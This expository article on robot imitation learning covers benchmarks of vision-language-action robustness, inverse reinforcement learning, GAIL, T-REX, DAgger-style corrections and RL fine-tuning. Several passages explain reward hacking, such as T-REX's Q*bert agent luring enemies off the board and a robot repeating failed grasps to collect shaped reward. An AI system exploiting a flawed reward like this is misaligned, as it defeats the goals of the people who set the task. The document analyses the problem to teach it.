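Several research groups have tested how far vision-language-action models depend on the conditions in their training recordings. Most start from LIBERO, a widely used set of tasks for a simulated robot arm, such as putting groceries in a basket. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that LIBERO's test and training tasks are the same, apart from barely visible shifts in where the objects start. Models that scored above 90% on the standard test fell close to zero when the researchers moved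 the objects further or changed the task slightly. The exception was π0.5, which still succeeded in 38% of trials with moved objects in one group of tasks.

The individual failures show what the models had learned instead. When the salad dressing was missing from the table, the robot still closed its gripper where the bottle usually stood. When the instruction was replaced with "xxx", it still fetched the salad dressing. A model that could put a bowl on the stove and could turn the stove on failed when instructed to do both.

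*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) varies seven conditions separately across 10,030 test tasks. The table gives success rates in per cent for π0 and for OpenVLA-OFT, a fine-tuned version of OpenVLA. The third column shows OpenVLA-OFT after extra training on over 20,000 varied runs. The last column shows a newer method, from *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026), that expresses the robot's movements relative to the scene instead of in fixed coordinates.

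| What changes | π0 | OpenVLA-OFT | OpenVLA-OFT, varied training | Newer method, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera position | 13.8 | 55.6 | 92.8 | 69.7 |
| Robot's starting pose | 6.0 | 21.7 | 30.3 | 66.0 |
| Wording of the instruction | 58.8 | 81.0 | 85.8 | 80.1 |
| Lighting | 85.0 | 92.7 | 94.9 | 98.3 |
| Background | 81.4 | 91.0 | 93.9 | 93.3 |
| Image noise | 79.0 | 78.6 | 89.3 | 84.0 |
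| Object layout | 68.9 | 68.7 | 77.6 | 82.1 |

The models performed well under new light and against new backgrounds, but badly when the geometry changed. Their good scores on reworded instructions are misleading. In one group of tasks, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well when Fei and colleagues deleted the instruction, and when they asked for the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup, its success rate dropped almost to zero. In LIBERO the scene usually shows which task to do, so the model could learn the tasks largely without using the words.

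Scores have since risen. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) puts π0.5 at 84.6% across all seven changes and π0 at 53.6%. *ΔWAM* (2026), a model that also predicts how the scene will change, reached 87.8% in October, including 96.2% with new starting poses. Both papers still report trouble with scene layout, the first with objects in places the training data did not cover, and the second with new viewpoints and large rearrangements.

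The models look less robust under a different list of changes. In *LIBERO-MOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) ran seven current models 93,800 times with 22 kinds of disturbance, including blocked views, false position readings and delayed commands. Success fell from between 79% and 97% to between 40% and 63%. Blocking part of the view was worst, leaving the models with a third of their normal success on average. π0.5 did best overall, at 63%, but strong motion blur reduced its success almost to nothing. OpenVLA-OFT failed nearly every trial when the instruction contained distracting text, although Fei and colleagues had found that it barely needed an instruction. Its response to words therefore seems to be erratic rather than simply absent. The two benchmarks' totals aren't directly comparable because their changes differ in severity, but a high score on one list of variables is evidently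 a poor guide to performance on another.

### How far variables combine

A robot can learn a task without a demonstration of every combination. The pouring experiments could not have worked otherwise. The right way to grip a mug, for example, hardly depends on the wallpaper, and if a robot can ignore the wallpaper, it has a fifth as many combinations to handle.

Xing and colleagues tested this more directly. After π0 had learned to go by the camera position, they added recordings of a third object filmed from both sides, which broke the link between camera and task. Success with the two original objects in their swapped positions rose from 20% to 75%, although the new recordings did not show those combinations. The policy had learned from the third object that the viewpoint does not determine the task, and this carried over to the other two. When they instead generated artificial images from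 the missing viewpoints, success rose to 55%.

There is also evidence that two changes together do more damage than their separate effects predict. Fei and colleagues tested OpenVLA-OFT with pairs of changes, running 2,000 trials for each condition. If the two changes did damage independently, the fraction of its original success rate that the policy keeps after both would equal the product of the fractions it keeps after each. (The paper uses a covariance, which is negative exactly when the fraction kept after both is below this product.) The measured fractions were consistently lower. So a policy that keeps 60% of its success after one change and 50% after another will probably keep less than 30% after both.

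A policy that keeps 90% of its success under each of ten changes looks robust in a test that makes one change at a time, as LIBERO-Plus and LIBERO-MOR mostly do. Even if the losses are independent, it keeps only 0.9^10, or 35%, of its success when all ten changes occur together, and moving to another kitchen can easily change ten things. The Fei result concerns one model in a simulator, and the 90% success in new places shows that a policy trained on varied places need not break down like this. It is reasonable to expect a policy to handle variables changing together only when its training data mix them.

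### What pre-training supplies

Pre-training on images can settle visual questions that demonstrations leave open, such as whether a mug in shadow is still a mug. In the pouring task, a policy that started from DINOv2, an image network pre-trained on a large collection of pictures, scored 0.90. The same network with random starting weights scored 0.03 after training on the same demonstrations. Larger pre-trained networks also did better than smaller ones, with three sizes scoring 0.66, 0.81 and 0.90. This is strong evidence that pre-training settles many of these questions, though it comes from a single task. The network still had to adapt to the robot recordings, since the score was 0.00 when the researchers froze it.

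Training on text should in principle supply other defaults, such as that people don't usually want their full cups cleared away. But the LIBERO results show that having this knowledge is not enough. The models that fetched salad dressing when told "xxx" had started from networks trained on language, and fine-tuning on narrow recordings taught them to act without using language. π0.5 lost less performance than the older models in both LIBERO-PRO and LIBERO-Plus, and Zhou and colleagues point to its larger network and more diverse training data. Even so, a default only describes what people usually want. If this owner likes her cups cleared away half full, pre-training won't reveal that, which raises the problem of inferring a goal from behaviour.

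### Varied in the right way

There is good evidence that varied data beat repeated data. It comes from thousands of real trials in the pouring study and from extra training by Fei and colleagues, which raised OpenVLA-OFT's total score from 67.9% to 79.5%. The second result calls for some caution because the researchers generated the new training runs with the same software as the tests. The deliberately varied data also helped unevenly, raising the camera score by 37 points but the score for new starting poses by only 9.

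Variety can also do harm when the variables don't change independently of each other. Xing and colleagues increased the number of camera positions in a simulated dataset from two to ten, but gave each task its own position. Success on new combinations of task and camera position fell to zero, because the camera position now identified the task perfectly.

The owner could choose the value of every variable at random before each run. In fifty runs, each of the five values of a variable would come up about ten times. Any particular pair of values, such as a glass mug and a full rack, would come up twice on average, with a 13% chance of not appearing. Changing one variable at a time takes almost as many runs and never shows two changes together. Random choice still misses most combinations of three values, since any particular one has a 67% chance of not appearing.

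Recording in a neighbour's kitchen as well would vary things she never thought to list. She should use the same mugs in both places. If she records only glass mugs next door and only china ones at home, the robot may learn to choose its grip based on the kitchen rather than the mug.

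## Inferring the goal behind the behaviour

A robot that had learned its owner's goal would need recordings from fewer kitchens. "Put the mug in the rack, upright and unbroken" describes success in her kitchen or her neighbour's, and for a robot with one arm or two, but the path her hand took is useful only if the furniture and the robot's joints are much the same. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis expect a robot that has learned the expert's motives to cope better when the task changes or when the surroundings respond differently to its actions.

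*Inverse reinforcement learning* tries to infer the goal behind demonstrations by looking for a reward that would explain the demonstrated behaviour. It is called inverse because ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and looks for behaviour that earns a lot of it. Once the robot has inferred a reward, it can plan or practise to earn that reward in its own circumstances.

*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses highway driving to show the appeal of inferring an expert's goal. Following the expert's exact path would not work, because the traffic is different each time. Writing the reward by hand is also hard. Abbeel and Ng could drive, but they did not believe they could put exact weights on following distance, speed, lane changes and distance from pedestrians.

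### From behaviour to reward

Ng and Russell set out the mathematics in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They assume that the demonstrator always acts optimally. Her chosen action, a₁, must then lead to situations that are on average at least as valuable as those any other action would lead to. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of university lecture slides, derives the condition from this assumption:

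P_(a₁)V ≥ P_a V, for every action a

The value V of a situation is the total reward the demonstrator can expect from there on, and P_a V is the average value of the situation that follows action a. Since V depends on the reward, each candidate reward either passes or fails this test.

Suppose a mug is either on the table or in the rack, and its owner can carry it to the rack or wait. Each step with the mug on the table earns a reward of r_T, and each step with it in the rack earns r_R. A factor γ, slightly below 1, makes each later step count a little less. If she always carries the mug, starting with it in the rack is worth r_R/(1 − γ), and starting with it on the table is worth r_T + γr_R/(1 − γ). The difference is r_R − r_T, so her behaviour is consistent with any rewards where r_R is at least as large as r_T. For example, r_R and r_T could be 1 and 0, 100 and 99, or even 5 and 5.

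To choose among the possible rewards, Ng and Russell look for one that makes the expert's behaviour optimal and also maximises some further property, such as the margin by which that behaviour beats the alternatives, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains. If rewards must lie between 0 and 1, maximising this margin gives 1 for the rack and 0 for the table. That choice is sensible, but it comes from the engineers, since the recordings fit the other rewards equally well.

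### Five ways to drive on a highway

Abbeel and Ng found a way to manage without the right reward. They describe each situation s with a list of *features*, φ(s), such as whether the car is in the right lane or has hit another car. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of these features, R(s) = w·φ(s), with unknown weights w. If μ is the average total of each feature over a run, with later steps discounted by γ, then the average total reward is w·μ. For any weights of length 1 or less,

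|w·μ − w·μ_E| ≤ ‖μ − μ_E‖

where μ_E is the expert's totals and μ is the learner's. A learner that nearly matches the expert's totals therefore does nearly as well by the expert's own standards, whatever they are.

The algorithm starts with a random policy. It finds the weights under which the expert beats every policy so far by the widest margin, then uses reinforcement learning to train a new policy for those weights. It repeats these two steps until the margin is small. An engineer can then pick one of the policies by hand or have the software draw one at random for each run. In the second case, the probabilities are set to bring the average totals as close as possible to the expert's.

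Abbeel and Ng tested this in a driving simulator. The car moved at a fixed 25 metres per second, faster than the rest of the traffic, and could change lanes or leave the road. One of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles, some deliberately dangerous. The algorithm ran for 30 rounds per style, and they chose a policy by inspection. The table gives percentages of driving time for the demonstrator and the learned policy, and the collision weight that produced the policy.

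| Style | In collision: person / policy | In right lane: person / policy | Weight on collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid other cars, prefer the right lane | 0.0 / 0.0 | 59.8 / 60.4 | −0.077 |
| Hit as many cars as possible | 11.7 / 13.3 | 47.0 / 57.6 | +0.234 |
| Keep right, leave the road to avoid cars | 0.0 / 0.0 | 70.6 / 74.5 | −0.106 |
| Drive off-road, return to hit cars | 6.0 / 5.7 | 29.1 / 26.7 | +0.108 |
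| Stay in the middle lane, ignore other cars | 6.0 / 5.4 | 0.0 / 0.0 | +0.009 |

The policies clearly picked up the styles from very little data. Abbeel and Ng's theory requires far more. With the 15 features used here, their formula gives about 19,000 demonstrations to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that the policy's reward differs from the expert's by at most a tenth of the maximum possible reward. The learned weights are less reliable than the behaviour. The middle-lane driver ignored other cars, but the weights give a small reward for hitting them.

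The features also limit what a demonstrator can convey. Here, they covered only the car's lane and its distance from the nearest car in that lane. A driver who swerved around animals could not have taught the car to do so, because no feature recorded animals. Abbeel and Ng prove that the loss from such gaps grows at most in proportion to the part of the reward that the features cannot express. The loss can still be large if the features omit something important, such as a child in the road.

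### Taxi drivers in Pittsburgh

Matching totals still leaves a choice, because many policies can have the same totals. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose the probabilities that match the demonstrators' totals while showing no other preference between paths. This leads to

P(ζ) = exp(θ·f_ζ) / Z

where ζ is a path, f_ζ is its feature totals, θ is the weights, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. A path's probability is therefore proportional to the exponential of its reward. If three routes have rewards of −10, −10 and −12, drivers take the first two 47% of the time each and the worst one 6% of the time. Unlike Ng and Russell's expert, these drivers can make mistakes, but costly mistakes are rarer.

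Training adjusts the weights in proportion to the difference between the recorded totals and the model's. If drivers average three miles of interstate per trip and the model predicts two, the weight on interstate miles goes up.

Ziebart and colleagues used GPS records from 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles, to infer what drivers care about when choosing a route. The road map had over 300,000 segments, described by 22 features covering road types, speeds, lanes and turns. Given the start and destination of a new trip, the model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's actual route. The figure was 72.4% for a model that assumed drivers take the fastest route, and 77.7% for the best rival method of learning from the trips. Inferring drivers' preferences evidently helps, though most of the gain over the fastest route does not depend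 on this method.

### Matching the situations visited

Reinforcement learning has to run again for each new guess at the reward, which is expensive. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, asked why anyone should infer a reward at all if the aim is only to act like the expert. Their method, known as GAIL, works on how often each combination of situation and action occurs. For a policy π, this is

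ρ_π(s, a) = π(a | s) Σ γᵗ P(s_t = s)

where the sum runs over all time steps t. They prove that if the reward can take any form, inferring it and then optimising for it produces a policy with exactly the expert's ρ. But exact matching would be a mistake with only a few recordings, because the robot would have to avoid every situation they happened to miss. GAIL therefore aims for an approximate match.

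"Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning" trains two networks against each other. The *discriminator*, D, estimates the probability that a given situation and action came from the robot rather than the expert. The other network is the policy, which chooses the robot's actions and is trained to reduce its total cost, where the cost of each step is log D. Suppose the robot spends 8% of its time hovering over the table and the expert spends 2%. The best estimate is D = 8/(8 + 2) = 0.8, for a cost of −0.22. If the robot spends 2% of its time at the rack and the expert spends 8%, D is 0.2 and the cost is −1.61. Because the cost is lower at the rack, further training moves the policy towards it. Once all the robot's percentages match the expert's, D is ½ everywhere.

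GAIL reduces compounding error because it trains on situations the robot itself gets into. If the robot drifts somewhere the expert never went, the discriminator can easily distinguish its behaviour from the expert's, and the policy receives a lower reward. Ho and Ermon tested this on nine simulated control tasks. On the hardest, a running humanoid, GAIL matched the expert with every amount of data they tried, while cloning never got above 60% of the expert's performance. Cloning needed less data than GAIL on a simple reaching task. GAIL also needed about as much practice as it took to train the expert from the true reward, which would be difficult on a physical robot.

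GAIL also gives up the main advantage of learning a goal. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) notes that GAIL does not recover the reward. A discriminator that outputs ½ everywhere gives a robot no goal to pursue in another kitchen. More recent theory, such as *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) on imitation with several agents, also describes GAIL as matching situations and actions.

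### Rewards that behaviour cannot tell apart

The rewards of 5 and 5 in the mug example illustrate a general problem. If every outcome earns the same reward, even if that reward is zero, then every action is optimal and any behaviour is consistent with that reward. Multiplying a reward by a positive number also does not change which behaviour is best.

A less obvious change is to give every situation s an arbitrary number Φ(s) and add

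γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for each move from s to s′. Over a whole run, the γΦ(s′) from each step cancels the −Φ(s) from the next. If Φ is zero at the end of the run, all that remains is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the run started. Every course of action from that start gains or loses the same amount, so the best one stays the best.

For example, suppose racking a mug earns 10, picking it up earns nothing, and γ is 0.9. The whole job is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. Now set Φ to 2 for a mug on the table, 5 for a mug in the gripper and 0 once the run is over. Picking up the mug then earns 0.9 × 5 − 2 = 2.5, and racking it earns 10 − 5 = 5, for a total of 2.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 7. Leaving the mug and ending the run used to earn 0 and now earns −2. Both totals dropped by 2, so the owner would act the same way under either reward.

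The difference can matter when the robot moves to a new kitchen. Suppose the inference software stores a reward for each situation and action, so it gives 2.5 for closing the gripper on a mug whether or not the grasp works. The new kitchen's mugs are slippery, and one of the robot's grasps always fails. Repeating that grasp for ever yields 2.5/(1 − 0.9) = 25, while a grasp that works yields only 7 in total, so the robot would do best by failing repeatedly. The problem disappears if the software recalculates the reward from where the mug ends up, because each failure then earns 0.9 × 2 − 2 = −0.2.

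### Slowing down near a school

People can also do the same thing for different reasons. Suppose a driver slows from 50 to 30 kilometres an hour outside a school every weekday morning. She may be obeying a limit that applies only on school days, protecting the children, or sparing her car from the speed bumps. The table shows her speed under each goal.

| Situation | Obey the limit | Protect children | Avoid jolts |
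|---|---|---|---|
| School day | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Holiday, playground empty | 50 | 50 | 30 |
| Holiday, children playing | 50 | 30 | 30 |

If the three goals start out equally likely, each still has a probability of one in three after two hundred school mornings. Observing the driver on one holiday provides more information than all of those mornings. Suppose that under each goal, the driver goes at the speed in the table 95% of the time and at the other speed 5% of the time. If she slows down on a holiday when the playground is empty, the probability that she cares about the bumps rises to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.05 + 0.05), or about 90%.

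A driver who slows down near a school may well care about the speed limit, the children and the speed bumps. On school days, all three always occur together, so the recordings determine only the sum of their weights. Weights of 6, 0 and 0 fit the recordings as well as 0, 0 and 6. A self-driving car with all the weight on the bumps would pass a school on a smooth road at full speed. As with the spurious cues that mislead cloned policies, the remedy is to record situations in which the possible reasons occur separately, but this requires someone to think of those reasons first.

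### What people want and how well they pursue it

So far, the demonstrator has been either perfect or imperfect in a known way. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They use the word *planner* for whatever turns a person's reward R into behaviour π, including all her skill, biases and mistakes:

π = p(R)

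The robot observes only the owner's behaviour, π, and for any reward, some planner p would produce that behaviour from it. If she chips one mug in twenty, she may want whole mugs and be slightly clumsy, or she may want to smash mugs and be very bad at it. The recordings would be the same in either case.

The natural response of preferring the simpler explanation can favour absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward together. By that measure, some absurd explanations are very simple. In one, the owner wants nothing and her planner does not depend on the reward. In another, she is perfectly rational and earns 1 point for whatever she does. Each program needs to contain little more than a description of her behaviour.

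A realistic explanation probably needs a longer program, because it has to specify how strongly each bias affects each decision and why, for example, an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this but call it a conjecture. Their point about opposites needs less support. If a planner and a reward fit the behaviour, so do the reversed planner and the reversed reward. Adding two minus signs hardly lengthens the program, so simplicity cannot distinguish the clumsy owner from the failed vandal.

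Program length depends on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann concede that in some contrived languages the realistic explanation would be the shortest. That seems to offer little help, because an engineer who picked such a language would be building in the answer. They do not conclude that inferring goals is hopeless. People often agree about one another's aims, so they must share assumptions about what others want and what counts as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*, and argue that a robot needs them too and cannot get them from observation alone.

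### Assumptions that would settle the reward

The exponential model of Ziebart and colleagues contains one such assumption, that mistakes are random and serious ones are rare. This assumption works badly for habits. Suppose the owner wants the dishwasher door shut but forgets to shut it 70% of the time. Fitting the model to her behaviour gives an open door a higher reward than a shut one, by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85 units. A robot that maximises this reward will leave the door open every time.

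Armstrong and Mindermann describe work by Evans and colleagues that infers preferences together with specific biases, such as short-sighted planning. This helps if the person has the biases in the model, but a wrong model can make a robot confident about a disastrous choice. They also mention a more flexible approach, in which a learned planner starts close to the exponential model and adapts to a person's systematic errors.

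Another proposal is to observe the person in several environments, as with the driver on a holiday. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a result by Amin and Singh that this can identify the reward, apart from its scale and an added constant. The result requires that the person act optimally and that the environments include every possible way for actions to change the situation.

For a demonstrator who makes random mistakes of the exponential kind, the condition is easier to meet. If she chooses action a in situation s with probability π(a | s), any reward that explains her behaviour has the form

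R(s, a) = log π(a | s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)]

where E is the average over what may happen next, and V can be any function at all. The last two terms are the harmless-looking addition from before, with Φ = −V. A second environment with the same reward gives a second formula for R, with its own V. Setting the two equal gives one equation for each situation and action, to find two unknown numbers per situation. If the environments respond to her actions differently enough, the only thing left open is a constant added to the whole reward.

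Her mistakes help here, because how often she makes each one shows how much she minds it. But the calculation requires the exact probability of every action, exact knowledge of both environments and the right value of γ, which is far more than fifty recordings in one kitchen can provide.

None of this answers Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, which already assumes that the robot knows the person's behaviour perfectly. Watching the failed vandal in a hundred kitchens would not rule out either explanation of her behaviour. The theorems work because they assume a particular relationship between what a person wants and what she does. Even a spoken statement of the goal helps only if the robot assumes that the speaker means it.

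### Better than the demonstrator

The usual methods look for a reward that makes the demonstrator seem close to optimal, which also ties the robot to her level of skill. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, asked for something else, a ranking of the demonstrations from worst to best. Their method, T-REX, trains a network to score each situation so that better runs get higher totals. If the totals for runs i and j are J_i and J_j, the model's probability that j is the better run is

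exp(J_j) / (exp(J_i) + exp(J_j))

Training adjusts the reward function to raise the predicted probability that run j is better than run i, for every pair in which j ranks higher. If the rewards total 1 for i and 3 for j, this probability is 88%. A reward of zero everywhere gives 50% for every pair, so even one ranked pair is evidence against it. A reinforcement learner then practises to maximise the learned reward. For example, if the better runs get further along a track, the learner can try to get further than any of them.

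Brown and colleagues tested T-REX on eight Atari games, with 12 demonstrations per game from partly trained programs, ranked by their true scores. T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven games, including Breakout, where it averaged 221 against the best demonstration's 32. It also beat the best demonstrations with two of three simulated robots. When paid workers ranked the Atari demonstrations by watching videos, they put between 63% and 88% of pairs in the right order, and T-REX still beat the demonstrator in five of the eight games.

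T-REX's failures show how heavily it depends on extrapolation. In Hero, it scored zero, while the best demonstration scored 13,235. In Q*bert, it scored 32,346 against a best demonstration of 800, although its learned reward predicted the true score poorly. It had learned to repeatedly lure an enemy off the edge of the board, which happened to earn points but appeared in none of the demonstrations. If the owner of a kitchen robot ranked faster runs higher, a robot that extrapolated from her rankings might start throwing the mugs to save time.

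Rankings also give the robot some evidence about what the owner wants, as distinct from how skilled she is. If she ranks the runs with chipped mugs last, it becomes much less plausible that she was trying to damage the mugs and failing, provided the robot assumes that she ranks honestly and can recognise a good run.

### The record on physical robots

GAIL and T-REX succeeded in simulators and games, but earlier work had already succeeded on physical machines. Ho and Ermon mention four-legged robots that used inverse reinforcement learning to plan their footsteps, and Abbeel, Coates and Ng used apprenticeship learning to fly a helicopter through flips and rolls.

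Inferred rewards seem to have played little part in the robot advances of 2025 and 2026. Of the 31 papers that Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis review in detail in their 2025 survey, five are on inverse reinforcement learning, and the newest of these dates from 2024. This is indirect evidence, since the survey covers more than robots. But Physical Intelligence trained π0 to fold laundry by fitting the recorded actions directly, without inferring a reward. A likely reason is that a robot can clone fifty recordings without moving, but can't use an inferred reward until it has an accurate model of its surroundings to plan with or has made a great many attempts at the real task.

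## Correction and practice after the demonstrations

Letting a robot attempt the real task is useful even without an inferred reward, because its teacher can see what her recordings lacked. For example, a robot trained by behavioural cloning might often stop with its gripper a centimetre short of the mug. The teacher never stopped there herself, so none of her fifty demonstrations shows what to do next, though she could say if asked.

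### Labelling the robot's own situations

Ross and colleagues built their algorithm DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", around asking her. With the mug robot, it would work like this:

1. The owner demonstrates the task, and the software trains a policy on her recordings.
2. The robot follows this policy. For every situation it gets into, the owner supplies the action she would have taken, but the robot carries on with its own.
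3. The software adds these labelled situations to all the earlier data and trains a new policy on the whole collection.
4. The owner and the software repeat steps 2 and 3, then keep whichever policy did best in testing.

In the early rounds, engineers can let the expert control a random share of the steps. Otherwise a bad policy may fill the data with situations that a better policy would never lead to.

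Cloning keeps errors rare only in the demonstrator's situations, which is why its worst-case loss grows with the square of T, the number of steps. Suppose instead that a policy disagrees with the expert in a fraction ε of the situations it gets into itself. Suppose also that one wrong action costs at most u if the expert takes over straight afterwards. Ross and colleagues prove that the policy then does worse than the expert by at most

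u T ε

This follows from considering runs that the robot starts and the expert finishes. Handing over one step later matters only if the robot chooses a different action from the expert at that step. This happens with average probability ε and makes the run worse by at most u. It takes T such changes to turn a run by the expert into a run by the robot.

With an error rate of ε = 0.01, a task of T = 100 steps and at most u = 3 steps lost per mistake, the robot loses at most three steps on average. The cloned robot that never recovered lost 37 on average, because its 1% error rate applied only until its first mistake. But if a mistake can't be undone, u may be as large as T, and the bound is again quadratic in T.

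DAgger also has to make ε small, even though each new policy leads to new situations. The proof measures each policy's error on the situations that policy leads to, then compares the average with the error of the single policy that does best on the situations from all rounds combined. After enough rounds, the average is almost as low, so at least one of the policies must be nearly as good as that single policy. Ross and colleagues show that roughly T rounds are enough, given unlimited data in each. They assume a bowl-shaped training loss with one lowest point, which neural networks generally don't have. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, cautions that the bounds rest on such assumptions and don't guarantee good results from limited data.

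In practice, DAgger can need far fewer rounds. Ross and colleagues tested it on Super Tux Kart, a racing game, on a track floating in space. A person supplied the steering, and a simple controller learned to steer five times a second from a shrunken image. Each round added one lap, or about 1,000 examples. With ordinary cloning, more laps by the expert did not reduce falls, because the laps were much alike. The kart trained with DAgger almost never fell off after five rounds, and after fifteen rounds, or about 50 minutes of labelled driving, it never did.

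Ross and colleagues found a similar gap in the expert's examples in Super Mario Bros. The expert, a planning program, always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so a Mario trained only to copy it often got stuck against one. With DAgger, Mario also got stuck during training, so the program controlling him could learn from the expert how to get out.

### Why people make poor labellers

The robot's owner would tire of labelling the thousands of situations that a planning program can label. Labelling the 300 images from a single run afterwards, at three seconds each, would take her 15 minutes. She would also have to name an angle for every joint, which hardly anyone can do from a picture.

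The teacher could instead move the leader arm as if she were in control while the robot follows its own policy. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) argue in *HG-DAgger* that this is likely to make people's labels worse, because the machine seems to respond late. For instance, a driver judges how far to turn the wheel by watching the car turn. If a policy is steering, the car doesn't respond to her, so she may turn the wheel too far. This method can also be unsafe, because the teacher isn't fully in control and can't prevent a crash.

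### Taking over and asking for help

Kelly and colleagues address this by letting the person decide when to take control. The robot acts alone until she steps in, and the software records what she does until she hands control back. This *human-gated* version of DAgger outperformed both the original DAgger and ordinary cloning in simulated and real driving tests.

Robot developers now use this method widely. In *Meituan-Robotics-0* (2026), which describes a model for tabletop tasks, the operator takes over when the robot stalls, makes a mistake or becomes unsafe, and returns control once the robot has recovered. Training then gives every retained example the same weight. *Learning to Fold* (2026), which describes a prizewinning entry in a garment-folding contest, weights examples unequally. The entry's developer treated each takeover as a sign of a recent failure and gave little weight to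 moments far from any takeover, when the robot was mostly doing fine.

Takeovers save labour, since helping for three seconds of a thirty-second run is easier than giving a whole new demonstration, but somebody has to watch the other 27 seconds. *ThriftyDAgger* (2021) has the robot ask for help when a situation seems new or risky, within a limit on the person's time. Lowering the thresholds for novelty and risk makes the robot ask more often. According to *Physical AI*, the approach works only as well as the robot's estimates of novelty and risk. A robot that sees a familiar mug in a familiar place would have no reason to ask whether the mug's owner has finished her tea.

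Supervision helps only with problems that occur during supervised runs. If a situation arises in one run out of a thousand, there is an 82% chance that 200 supervised runs won't include it.

### When the teacher corrects badly

Correcting a robot can be harder than demonstrating a task, because the person has to take over while the robot is making a mistake. *ROVE* (2026) reports that people who take over a humanoid robot often hesitate, move inefficiently or do the wrong thing, because they have to control its whole body and its hands. A policy that clones these corrections can reproduce the same flaws.

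*BEE* (2026) deals with the problem by measuring how consistent the corrections are in each direction of movement. If people always lower the gripper to the same height but approach the mug from different sides, the method keeps the robot close to that height and gives it more freedom to find the best side through practice. Across three real tasks and a simulated one, robots trained this way succeeded in 91.2% of trials on average, compared with 57.5% and 42.1% for two other reinforcement learning methods given the same amount of practice data. The robots trained with *BEE* also needed the fewest interventions on the real tasks.

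### Practising from a head start

A person can correct a robot only when she can see what it did wrong and do better herself. Reinforcement learning avoids this limit because it needs only a score for the result, but an untrained policy may never succeed. Suppose clearing a mug takes twenty decisions, and a random policy gets each one right half the time. It would succeed in about one attempt in a million, and a million attempts at thirty seconds each would take about a year. A policy cloned from demonstrations that gets each decision right 95% of the time would succeed in 36% of attempts (0.95^20), so it would soon have both successes and failures to learn from.

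In *EXPO-FT* (2026), if a general-purpose policy can't already do the task reasonably well, the researchers first train it on human demonstrations. They start reinforcement learning only once it succeeds in around 40% of attempts or more. An operator can still replace individual actions within a chunk, which reduces the amount of trial and error.

The robot must then avoid unlearning what the demonstrations taught it. A common solution is to maximise

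reward − β × (difference from the earlier policy)

where β sets the price of departing from the earlier policy. With a high β, the robot mostly refines what it already does. With a low β, it can find better movements but is more likely to exploit an error in the score.

### Physical Intelligence's espresso machine

In *π*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) combined demonstrations, takeovers and practice in a method called RECAP. They used it to train a successor to the company's π0.5 model, first on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations and then on one task at a time. The company says its later generalist model, π0.7, can match these task-specific specialists.

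In each round, the robots attempt the task, sometimes alone and sometimes with an expert ready to take over. People then judge whether each attempt succeeded. The reward is −1 for every step, so slow attempts score worse, with a large penalty at the end of a failed one. A second network, the *value function*, learns to predict the rest of the score from the camera images and the instruction. If it expects success in 1,000 steps, the value is −1,000. (The software rescales these numbers so that long and short tasks are comparable.)

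A failure's cause may lie well before the failure itself. Physical Intelligence's *π*0.6* (2025), the company's summary of the work, gives the example of a robot that picks up an espresso machine's filter holder at a bad angle and only later struggles to insert it. The value function helps to locate the mistake, because the expected score should drop at the grasp. RECAP calculates the *advantage* of an action as

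A = reward over the next 50 steps + value after them − value now

Fifty steps last one second. If the predicted time to success drops from 1,000 steps to 900 in that second, the advantage is −50 − 900 + 1,000 = 50. If the robot fumbles and the prediction rises to 1,100 instead, the advantage is −150.

The software labels each action as positive or negative, depending on whether its advantage is above a threshold, and trains the policy on all of them with the label as an extra input. On the robot, the label is set to positive. The policy therefore chooses actions in proportion to

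(how often it has seen the action) × (how often the action was positive)

Suppose 80% of the recorded grasps come from the left and 20% from the right, and that 20% of the grasps from the left and 90% of those from the right were positive. Multiplying each side's share by its positive rate gives 0.16 and 0.18, so the policy now grasps from the right 53% of the time instead of 20%. It can't choose a grasp that nobody has tried. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that their robots explore little beyond the policy's own randomness and the human corrections.

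RECAP labels every correction as positive, which assumes that experts always correct well. But Amin and colleagues don't rely on corrections alone. They point out that taking over disrupts the robot's work, that even experts do it inconsistently, and that it doesn't teach finer qualities such as speed. With T-shirts and shorts, the robots became nearly as fast as the experts, who then found it hard to give useful corrections.

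The table shows how much data the robots collected after the demonstrations. The changes are relative to the same model after it had trained on demonstrations for the task.

| Task | Attempts alone | Attempts with corrections | Reported change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold T-shirts and shorts | 300 in each of two rounds | None | 50% more items an hour |
| Fold varied laundry | 450 | 287 | More than twice as many an hour, about half the failures |
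| Make a double espresso | 414 | 429 | More than twice as many an hour, about half the failures |
| Assemble, label and stack boxes | 600 in each of two rounds | 360 in each of two rounds | Twice as many an hour |

The 429 corrected attempts at the espresso task took at most 24 hours of robot time, if none ran past the 200 seconds allowed in the tests, and the experts were in control for only part of that time. This is a modest amount of work for such an improvement, but the 414 attempts without help contributed too, and Amin and colleagues don't separate the two effects. The T-shirt result is easier to interpret because nobody corrected the robots.

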